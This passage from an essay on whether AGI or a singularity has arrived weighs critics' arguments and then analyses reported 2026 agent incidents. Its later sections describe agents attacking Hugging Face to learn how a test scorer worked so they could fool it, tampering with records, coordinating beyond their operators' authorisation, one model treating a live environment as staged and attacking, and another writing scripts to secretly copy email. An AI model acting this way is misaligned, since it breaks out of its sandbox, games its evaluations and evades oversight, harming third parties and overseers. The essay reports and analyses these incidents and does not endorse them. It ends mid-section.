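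Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters, but some of it now favours the machines, because a model that learns the rules of an unpublished game while playing it cannot be looking up the answers. When another reader asked whether any performance could persuade him, Maudlin said that output alone never could. He thinks only finding out how the models work can settle the question. Bergen himself told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

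Daniel Story objected to the definition. Chen and colleagues start from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics say that some of these tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias, although their own definition takes humans as its standard. The word "almost" allows some exceptions, and it is debatable whether controlling a body is a cognitive task. Still, their conclusion becomes much easier to reach if they leave out the tasks that models do badly.

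Another dispute concerned hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Chen and colleagues replied that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi answered that the models' mistakes can be completely different in kind from human ones. Another reader added that a philosophy professor can usually say where their own knowledge is thin, whereas a model's errors are "completely unpredictable". "Completely" is too strong, since one can measure how often a model errs on a given type of question. But the models' poor sense of what they don't know is a better objection than the fact that they make mistakes.

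*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, rejects the question. It describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. Kenny Easwaran noticed that Chen and colleagues deal with this possibility in a few lines. They assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that they don't as too far removed from most discussion of AI.

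### Whether there is any such thing

#### LeCun and Hassabis

Some prominent people in AI hold the view that Chen and colleagues set aside. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they cannot search through or remember enough moves. According to Fast Company (2025), he thinks we seem general to ourselves only because there are many problems we cannot imagine.

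Demis Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, so in theory it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

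LeCun and three co-authors replied in February, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, not by any objective measure.

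Simple arithmetic supports them. A panel of 30 switches has 2³⁰ settings, or about a billion. If a rule decides whether a lamp is on for each setting, there are 2 to the power of about a billion possible rules. People quickly learn rules such as "on if the third switch is up". But almost all of the possible rules have no pattern, and learning one of those means memorising about a billion separate answers.

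No machine could learn such a rule from a few examples either, so nothing is general in LeCun's sense. Hassabis's sense is too broad, because even a home computer from the 1980s could run any program, including any learning program, if it had unlimited time and memory. Neither standard helps to decide whether an AI system is as general as a person. That requires comparing what each can learn given the time and memory it actually has.

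Goldfeder and colleagues want something similar. They would replace AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. They and Hassabis hardly differ on the facts about human beings. Both say that people can learn an impressive but limited range of things.

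#### Abilities that conflict

Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist and philosopher who studies how children learn, also denies that general intelligence exists, but for a different reason: she thinks some mental abilities interfere with one another. She gave an example from computing in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an interview recorded in October 2025. A program searching for a solution can make small changes to its best answer so far or jump to a very different one. A technique called simulated annealing starts with large jumps and gradually shifts to small changes.

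Gopnik says that four-year-olds jump to new ideas, while adults mostly refine what they know. In *Transmission Versus Truth*, she extends the idea to the whole of life, with childhood for exploring, adulthood for gathering resources, and old age for caring for others and passing on culture. She told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that IQ tests mostly measure how well someone does at school, and that doing well at school conflicts in many respects with being good at exploring.

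Cowen objected that people who are more open to new experience tend to have higher IQs. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, which is the pattern behind *g*. But both findings compare different people, whereas Gopnik describes conflicts within one mind. The two are compatible, just as a runner who trains for sprints gives up some endurance, yet a fit person beats an unfit one at both distances. Gopnik's conflicts may matter less for a machine, because a company can run one copy of a model to try wild ideas and another to check them.

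#### Models as libraries

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and argues that it is a mistake to think of them as minds at all. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. Gopnik made the point to Cowen by asking whether he or the Berkeley library knows more.

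Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and set new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but they think current systems are very far from it and that making them larger will not help. In a later essay, quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell wrote that this perspective "pushes Singularity thinking to one side". The perspective does not make AI unimportant, since print changed the world without being intelligent.

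Cowen replied that the comparison overlooks reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He said that if he invents an economics problem nobody has seen, such a model usually beats the human economists. Gopnik answered that the model has picked up patterns of reasoning from text and reproduces them. She would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something new about the world.

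That is a fair test, and AI has since come closer to passing it. In Anthropic's supervision study, Claude agents designed every experiment themselves. Gopnik could reasonably remain unconvinced, because people had chosen the problem and the experiments took place entirely inside computers. The comparison with a library describes how a model gets its knowledge from text, but it fits less well when an agent uses that knowledge to design experiments and sees the results.

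#### Two uses of one word

Some of the disagreement comes from professional habit. Mitchell (2024) writes in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that many AI practitioners view intelligence very differently from people who study human and animal minds. In spring 2026 she and the neuroscientist John Krakauer held a three-day meeting of specialists from both sides. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), AI companies treat intelligence as a set of small tasks and track it with benchmarks. Cognitive scientists avoid an overall definition and run experiments that compare one ability or one species with another. Their view of intelligence also includes things that are hard to turn into tasks, such as learning from other people and doing art or science out of curiosity.

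This caution limits what researchers can show. Without an overall definition of intelligence, they can show that a machine lacks something people have, but not that general intelligence requires it. According to *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), there are many definitions of general intelligence but no plausible theory of it. Burnell and colleagues, who based their ten-part profile on cognitive science, also admit that many debates in the field are unsettled.

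### The abilities said to be missing

#### Learning that lasts

Nick Bostrom compares current AI to a recruit for whom every day is the first day at work, because nothing carries over from the day before. People who build AI also think the models lack continual learning, which is learning that continues after training. In December 2025, Demis Hassabis named it as one of the things AGI still needs (Bouchard, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*). According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, says that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still can't learn from experience.

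In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to give a small language model this ability. They had the model write its own study notes on a passage, retrained it on those notes, and rewarded it for notes that helped it answer questions. It then correctly answered 47 per cent of questions about the passages without being able to consult them, compared with 33.5 per cent after retraining on the passages alone. But as the model studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, is one reason companies do not let their models keep learning.

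An agent can also write notes and read them later, and better handling of memory made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Notes work well for facts and plans, but less well for skills such as playing the violin, which are hard to learn from written instructions.

Cases of amnesia suggest that intelligence does not require the ability to form lasting memories. Henry Molaison, an American who could hardly form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had an above-average IQ. One reader of Daily Nous compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, another memory disorder, and argued that such deficits don't deprive anyone of general intelligence. But Molaison needed care for the rest of his life. A system with his condition might reason well about any problem it was given and still be unable to learn a job through experience.

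#### Learning from little data

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) called for machines that use what they already know to draw rich conclusions from very few examples, as people do. Language models learn from far more language than children do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its 2024 model, Llama 3, on more than 15 trillion fragments of text, roughly 100,000 times as much.

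Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed a single year. This is true of chess, but the slow learner may need another ten years to master a new game, and general intelligence is largely about learning new tasks. Freschi objects that the comparison also hides the size of the gap between babies and models, which suggests to her that babies recognise patterns in a way that models don't.

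A fairer comparison would count only the examples a model needs after its initial training, since a child's brain also starts with what evolution built into it. ARC-AGI-3 is the best recent experiment of this kind, and Astra nearly always needed fewer moves than the median player who finished. That is strong evidence against the claim that models always need far more examples than people, at least in small games that may resemble their training.

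#### Models of cause and effect

Moving a barometer's needle by hand shows that the barometer doesn't cause storms, though someone who only watched it fall before a storm might think it did. Gopnik thinks children learn about causes in this way, through actions that are really small experiments. She describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado, in which he banged the avocado, picked it up and turned it over, and got none of it into his mouth. A language model learns mainly from text that people wrote, though that text includes reports of a great many experiments.

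According to Chen and colleagues, a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Many language models can do this in ordinary cases, such as predicting what would happen to a glass if someone pushed it off a table.

However, a system can make good predictions without finding the cause of what it predicts. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and three colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a neural network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that has discovered Newton's law of gravity. The network did badly, and the formulas that best described its answers made no physical sense and differed from one group of solar systems to another.

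This failing is not unique to machines, since astronomers also predicted the planets' movements fairly well for centuries before Newton. The network was also much narrower than a commercial language model, which is trained on text about Newton. Current models can use causal rules, but Claude Opus 5's mixed results on private puzzle games suggest they are less reliable at finding unfamiliar ones.

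#### Common sense

People rely on facts that nobody states. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine has to go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. It would have to guess where people keep cups and notice if the milk had spoiled. No programmer could list every such fact, so a system that works in any kitchen must infer the facts it was not given. Goldfeder and colleagues use the example to argue, against Chen and colleagues, that ability with language is not enough for general intelligence.

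Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried something similar in October 2025. It put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and asked them to deliver butter in an office. The models had to work out which package contained the butter, notice if the person who wanted it had moved, and wait for that person to take it. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent. Some of the failures were in spatial planning, which is not quite the same as common sense, and newer models may do better.

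The usual reply is that people also make silly mistakes. Duraisamy, who thinks general intelligence has arrived in an uneven form, says the models' failures are less catastrophic than they used to be. But how often mistakes happen matters a great deal for common sense, since even a cook who gets 95 steps out of 100 right will ruin many dinners.

#### A body with needs

Critics who say that intelligence needs a body mean different things by it. Will Conner, another of the readers, thinks the main point is feedback, because an intelligent system has to act, see what happens and adjust. AI agents partly meet this requirement without a physical body when they write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

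Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney go further, arguing that human intelligence cannot be separated from being a living creature that must eat, sleep and belong. These needs, they say, give people their goals and a reason to care about the outcome. A robot would not meet this standard just by having arms and cameras. The claim is hard to test, because Riemer and Peter would count any machine that did well without needs as a different sort of thing, not as a counterexample.

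Chen and colleagues answer that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio. They also cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a poor example, as Conner points out, because he was never without a body. He also grew up able-bodied and became ill only at about 21, so his life shows that a person can stay intelligent after losing the ability to move, but not that anyone could become intelligent without it. The alien is a better example, because if it solved our problems and explained its reasoning, few people would need to know whether it had bodily needs before calling it intelligent. Having a body with needs may be how humans became intelligent, but it may not be necessary for every intelligent thing.

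#### Goals of one's own

Riemer and Peter add that an agent's goal is in text outside the model, which the surrounding software feeds back to it at every step, and that the model does nothing without that software. Conner thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in new situations. If so, he says, language models may be incapable of general intelligence even in principle.

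Where the goal is stored seems unimportant, since working from a written list doesn't make a person less intelligent. Chen and colleagues go further and deny that intelligence requires goals of one's own. They compare a model to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner found this far too brief, and he has a point, because the example assumes that a perfect answering machine would have *general* intelligence.

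Final goals are different from the intermediate goals that serve them. A lawyer takes the final goal from the client but has to decide which documents to look for and when to settle. Nobody could handle an unfamiliar case without setting such intermediate goals. AI agents set them routinely, and Anthropic's did so when they chose their own experiments. A system with a final goal of its own would be more independent, and probably more dangerous, but it is hard to see why it would be better at solving problems.

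### Claims that it is impossible

Engineers might close each of these gaps as they improve the systems. But in 2024 Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed to have proved that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish except in small cases. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) sets out their argument and disputes it.

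The data consist of pairs, each with a situation *s* and what a person did in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that would be suitable in situation *s*. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given length, for which

probability that A(s) is in Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε.

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in the set. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are suitable, a program that chooses at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The new program only has to beat that by some small margin ε, and the method only has to find such a program some of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is intractable, in four steps:

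1. Take a source that produces strings of zeros and ones, each with a one-digit answer. Either some short program predicts the answer every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Telling which is the case is known to be intractable.
2. Suppose that somebody had an efficient method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it these strings as "situations" and the answers as "behaviours".
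3. If a perfect short program exists, the method will find one that beats the coin. If none exists, it cannot.
4. Testing the result on fresh strings therefore reveals which case holds. The method would solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy objects to the second step. The method was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires it to learn from any source. Human behaviour is highly structured. Records of people playing chess, for example, contain almost only legal moves. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on arbitrary strings of digits.

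He shows that the same proof would rule out things that are plainly possible. The mathematics does not change if you replace "human behaviour" with "whether a picture is brighter than a certain average", yet a computer can easily learn to sort pictures by brightness. The proof establishes that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, including ones designed to be unlearnable, such as scrambling a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and if the data include their working, the procedure may become easy to learn. If the data leave out the key, no learner could succeed, but nobody would expect a generally intelligent person to guess it either. A sound proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour,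 which nobody has. It would also have to allow for learning systems whose design suits the problem, as the design of some neural networks suits images. Guerzhoy seems to be right that this proof fails to rule out human-like AI, though he does not claim to have shown that such AI is possible.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) reaches the same conclusion as van Rooij and colleagues without relying on their theorem. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, and that no model we can build will capture how they behave. They describe the world as "non-ergodic", which means roughly that even a very long record of the past does not give reliable statistics for the future. They therefore expect a system trained on such a record to fail when circumstances change.

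This is a real difficulty for systems that learn from old data, but people cannot predict the world accurately either. They manage by noticing that something has gone wrong and trying something else. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that people do this by some means other than a mathematical model. They would then have to show that no machine could use those means, and the world's unpredictability alone does not prove that.

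## Tool-using agents as evidence of a singularity

Landgrebe and Smith expect AI systems to fail when circumstances change. In July 2026, however, hundreds of agents spent days working their way around obstacles that nobody had prepared them for, and Musk cited such episodes when he declared that we are in the singularity. He did not spell out his reasoning, but it seems to be this:

1. Agents now work for long periods without supervision.
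2. In the course of that work, they have done things that nobody intended.
3. AI has therefore escaped human prediction or control, which is one of the things people mean by a singularity.

The first two statements are true, but the third does not follow from them. Web servers run for years with nobody watching. Unintended behaviour is not new either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

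### The incidents

- In January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and more than 1.5 million of them signed up within days.
- In July, about 700 OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
- Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models acted on outside computer systems during tests that should have had no internet connection, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports.
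- In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an agent it was testing had invented several identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project.
- Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) links this to similar disclosures by Meta.

Moltbook is the weakest of these cases. According to Fortune (2026), Musk followed his remark about the "very early stages" by saying that humanity uses far less than a billionth of the Sun's power. That sounds more like a comment on how far civilisation has to go than a claim that the bots were out of control.

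Some of the posts were alarming. A bot called "evil" announced that the age of humans would end, according to Entrepreneur's *‘We Are the New Gods’*. But Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that some people appeared to be posing as bots on the site, and a real bot may simply post what its owner asks for. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of writing by AI agents, calls the site's contents a "uniquely messy corpus". Marek Kowalkiewicz, a professor of the digital economy in Australia, had his own bot join. It used $20 of computing in a few hours, and he found the conversation "mind-numbingly dull".

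### Whether poor security explains the attack

Jon Crowcroft, who compared self-improving AI with compilers, told Live Science that the Hugging Face breach was due to "incompetence on both sides". He said that engineers isolate risky software all the time, and that he had helped build such a system for confidential data in Britain's health service.

OpenAI's investigation gives him a good deal of support. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the company let the run continue, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI did not learn its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later.

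Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that the weakness in OpenAI's test environment was old. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. If the weakness was the same, the change in behaviour must come partly from the newer models, which were more skilled and more persistent.

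The British case is harder still for Crowcroft to explain, because AISI had deliberately allowed the agent internet access, so stronger containment would not have helped. Crowcroft also dismissed the July attack as "script kiddie automation", the work of an amateur running other people's tools, and said that the agents got nothing confidential. OpenAI, however, reports that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws and obtained a limited amount of private data.

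Marcus says that a person at OpenAI launched the run and that the company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. He argues that an AI system doesn't count as uncontrollable if people have to give it this much help. Later evidence mostly supports him. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in the ordinary ChatGPT harness.

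If the number of attackers had also fallen a hundredfold, seven would have remained, and only one agent was needed to start the message board they used to coordinate. OpenAI expects other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon, including models that anyone can download and run with whatever safeguards they choose. Marcus is right that OpenAI could have prevented this attack, but that gives little assurance about future attacks.

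People had foreseen this type of event. IST ran exercises in April and June 2025 about an AI company losing control of a system. The form the event took still surprised the experts. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got wrong before she joined METR's investigation, including the number of agents and how much they communicated. Experts are often wrong about the details of accidents whose general type they expected. Such errors fall well short of the collapse of forecasting that a singularity in Vinge's sense would bring.

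### What the agents were trying to do

On 27 July Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the agents had not set their own goals and could not sustain themselves. METR published its findings a month later, so they are a good test of his claim about goals.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. OpenAI had launched the agents separately and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found the message board. Many of these agents had a task that was impossible because of a fault in the test. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

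Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers reached in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI had not included the check on how answers were reached in its version of the test, and the agents could simply have submitted theirs.

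This supports Jackson, because people had set the test and the agents were trying to pass it. Other findings support Jackson less clearly, because some agents got their immediate goals from other agents rather than from the people who had launched them. Some abandoned their own tasks to help what they called the "swarm". Others took risks likely to make them fail, or ended their own runs, so that the rest could learn something about the scorer.

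Even so, the agents took up an existing goal rather than choosing their own. They were still trying to get good marks on OpenAI's test, and OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of training in which it had taught models to work together. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They tampered with records to fool the scorer.

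These conclusions about motive are less secure than the numbers. They rest on the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked, and there was so much of it that METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, which left out the following week, when agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's computing system.

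The other cases fit Jackson's account at least as well. IST concludes that the agents in the OpenAI, Anthropic and British incidents were focused on completing a task, or appearing to, and had no broader aim. The instructions given to Anthropic's models also wrongly described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. One Claude model wrote that its next action would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided the environment was staged and went ahead.

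In a more puzzling incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent lost its working context and then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of training models to resist hidden malicious instructions, but it is not sure. If nothing in the task called for the scripts, this incident comes closer than the July attack to showing an agent with an aim that nobody gave it, but a few unused scripts are weak evidence that the aim was lasting or that there was one.

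### The model and the system around it

Riemer and Peter of the University of Sydney would object that the goal belongs to the surrounding software, not the model. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) similarly argues that such systems only appear to pursue goals, and recommends studying the properties of whole systems instead.

That recommendation also suggests an answer to Riemer and Peter. The attacker of Hugging Face was a system made up of models, the software that ran them and the message board they shared, not a model by itself. The same models behaved very differently in the ChatGPT harness, so judging how dangerous an agent is requires examining the whole system.

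In July, agents also wrote part of the text that steered other agents. One agent took over the unfinished work of another that had a smaller budget, then handed out hundreds of assignments. The goal was outside every model, as Riemer and Peter say, but it passed from one agent to the next and outlasted individual runs. The models' weights did not change during the attack, but the agents' discoveries stayed on the message board, where new agents could use them.

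But if the whole system is the agent, it also includes OpenAI's chips and electricity, and the staff who started the runs and could end them. So although this view makes it easier to say that the attacker had a goal, it also makes it harder to argue that the attacker was independent of people.

Riemer and Peter are also right that talk of a "rogue" agent can excuse bad engineering. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. One can avoid the word and still say that these systems did things their operators had not authorised.

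### Five properties

It helps to separate five things that an incident might show:

1. Long unsupervised work means that an agent keeps going for hours or days with nobody checking each step.
2. Unintended means are methods that the people in charge did not foresee or allow.
3. Self-chosen ends are final goals that do not come from a person's instructions.
4. Self-maintenance is the ability to keep running, and to find the necessary computing power, when people stop providing it.
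5. Self-improvement means that the system makes itself or its successors more capable.

The first two make an agent useful and risky. The third and fourth together would make it independent of people, and an intelligence explosion requires the fifth.

| Incident | Long unsupervised work | Unintended means | Self-chosen ends | Self-maintenance | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | partly, since owners could step in | no clear example | impossible to tell | no, owners paid | no |
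| OpenAI and Hugging Face | yes, for days | yes | partly, since agents adopted one another's goals | partly, since they kept access to systems | shared tools only |
| Anthropic's tests | unsupervised, but duration unclear | yes | no | no | no |
| British test | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Google's test | unclear | yes | no sign | no sign | no sign |

The July agents did not maintain themselves for long. Early on 12 July, many of their runs ended at once, for reasons METR does not know. All the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified were among the agents stopped, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. Some agents ended their own runs to help the group, which is the opposite of self-preservation, though a group can outlive members that sacrifice themselves. Other agents then gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems, until the company began shutting down the runs on 19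 July.

Agents have also shown small signs of looking for resources. In one of the Anthropic tests, a model tried and failed to get money for something it needed to finish its task. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent made by the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency. An agent that could earn enough to rent its own chips would be much harder to stop, but neither came close to earning that much.

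Some experts expect self-maintenance soon. Cotra wrote in August that agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports that Amodei warned in September that a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Andreas Kugi of the Vienna University of Technology objects, in Stanzl's *Will die KI wirklich die Weltherrschaft?*, that such scenarios assume wide access to digital systems and overlook limits on data, computing power and energy. Cotra and Amodei would not need to forecast this ability if the agents of July had already shown it.

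The July agents built better tools for cheating and shared them, but they did not produce a better model. Evidence of that stronger kind of self-improvement has to come from the agents that do AI research inside the companies.

Whether people lost control depends on how strictly the term is defined. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and for about a week in July OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing, so it could hardly constrain them. IST puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and British incidents at level 2 on a scale from 0, normal operation, to 5, where the means of control have fundamentally failed. A temporary loss of control is a serious failure, but OpenAI regained control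 once it noticed the problem, so the July attack does not amount to a singularity.

### An intelligence explosion made of many agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people and AI agents interacting. They think people are looking for the wrong kind of event when they look for a single machine that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone.

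They base this on history, arguing that earlier leaps came from new ways of combining minds. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in practice more intelligent than he was.

Evans and colleagues also see the pattern inside single models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning starts to resemble a debate in which different voices question and correct one another. In their experiments, encouraging such conversations made models more accurate on hard problems. Agents can now make copies of themselves, give each copy part of a job and combine the results. Evans and colleagues call Moltbook an "embryonic" glimpse of this future, and conclude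 that in a real sense the intelligence explosion "is already here".

That conclusion depends on using "intelligence explosion" in a different sense from Good's. Evans and colleagues use it for the appearance of a new social unit that thinks better than its members. Writing would qualify under this definition, although it took thousands of years to spread. Good meant a process in which each improvement makes the next one easier, so one can accept their whole account and still deny that an explosion in his sense has begun.

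A fair test of the social idea would give the same model and the same total computing power to two sets of agents, and let only one set communicate. Call the result

G(n) = output of *n* connected agents ÷ output of *n* isolated agents.

If G is 1, a thousand agents are no more capable together than a thousand working separately. If it is above 1, communication makes the group more capable. If it also rises with *n*, larger societies of agents have an advantage over smaller ones. This would be an explosion in Good's sense only if the agents used that advantage to design better agents or better ways of organising them, and each round made the next one faster.

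The Hugging Face attack is the closest thing to such a test so far, though it had no control group. METR thinks the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. The agents divided up the work and developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, the sort of institution that Evans and colleagues expect. But they also duplicated work and interfered with one another, and METR cannot say how much of the coordination helped.

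The group also spread a mistake. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, because newcomers kept reading on the message board that the scorer would catch them. An agent that had ignored this advice and submitted its answer would have passed, so G was probably below 1, at least on this point.

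## Solved mathematical problems as evidence of superintelligence

The Hugging Face agents tried to fool an automatic scorer. A mathematical proof is much harder to fake, because a computer can verify every step if the proof is written in suitable code. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He had produced it with Claude, and it runs to about 17 million lines of checkable code. Two days later Musk welcomed everyone to the Singularity without giving an argument, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that if AI can solve the hardest intellectual problem there is, a lack of intelligence no longer holds it back in other fields.

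### What the hypothesis claims

The zeta function begins as an endless sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler found that the same function equals a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied the points where it equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½, so they lie on a single line.

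*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the zeros determine how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. The standard estimate for the number of primes below a million is 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. A zero with real part σ produces errors in the count of primes up to x that grow roughly like x^σ. If every real part is ½, the errors in counting up to a trillion are on the scale of its square root, a million. A zero with real part ¾ would allow errors on the scale of a billion. Computers had tested enormous numbers of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many zeros, so only a proof could rule one out.

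### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

Alpöge's code is written in Lean, which has a small core program, called the kernel, that checks each step against basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a language model is fuzzy and statistical, while the kernel is completely literal. Claude's mistakes therefore don't matter as long as the final proof passes. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem it proves is the one people care about.

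The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a certificate published the day after the release, covers this problem too. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The communities checked four things:

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, in a form that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same raw proof.
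3. The code proves that statement. A file could use the famous name for a weaker claim, for instance by redefining "zero" to leave out the awkward ones. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that they cannot accept a false one.

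The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have interfered. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately checked the proof and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The theorems also cover a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which describe, for example, how primes divide among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. They do not cover every wider family of L-functions.

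Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. Doubt about the theorem is therefore a weak reason to doubt that superintelligence has arrived.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

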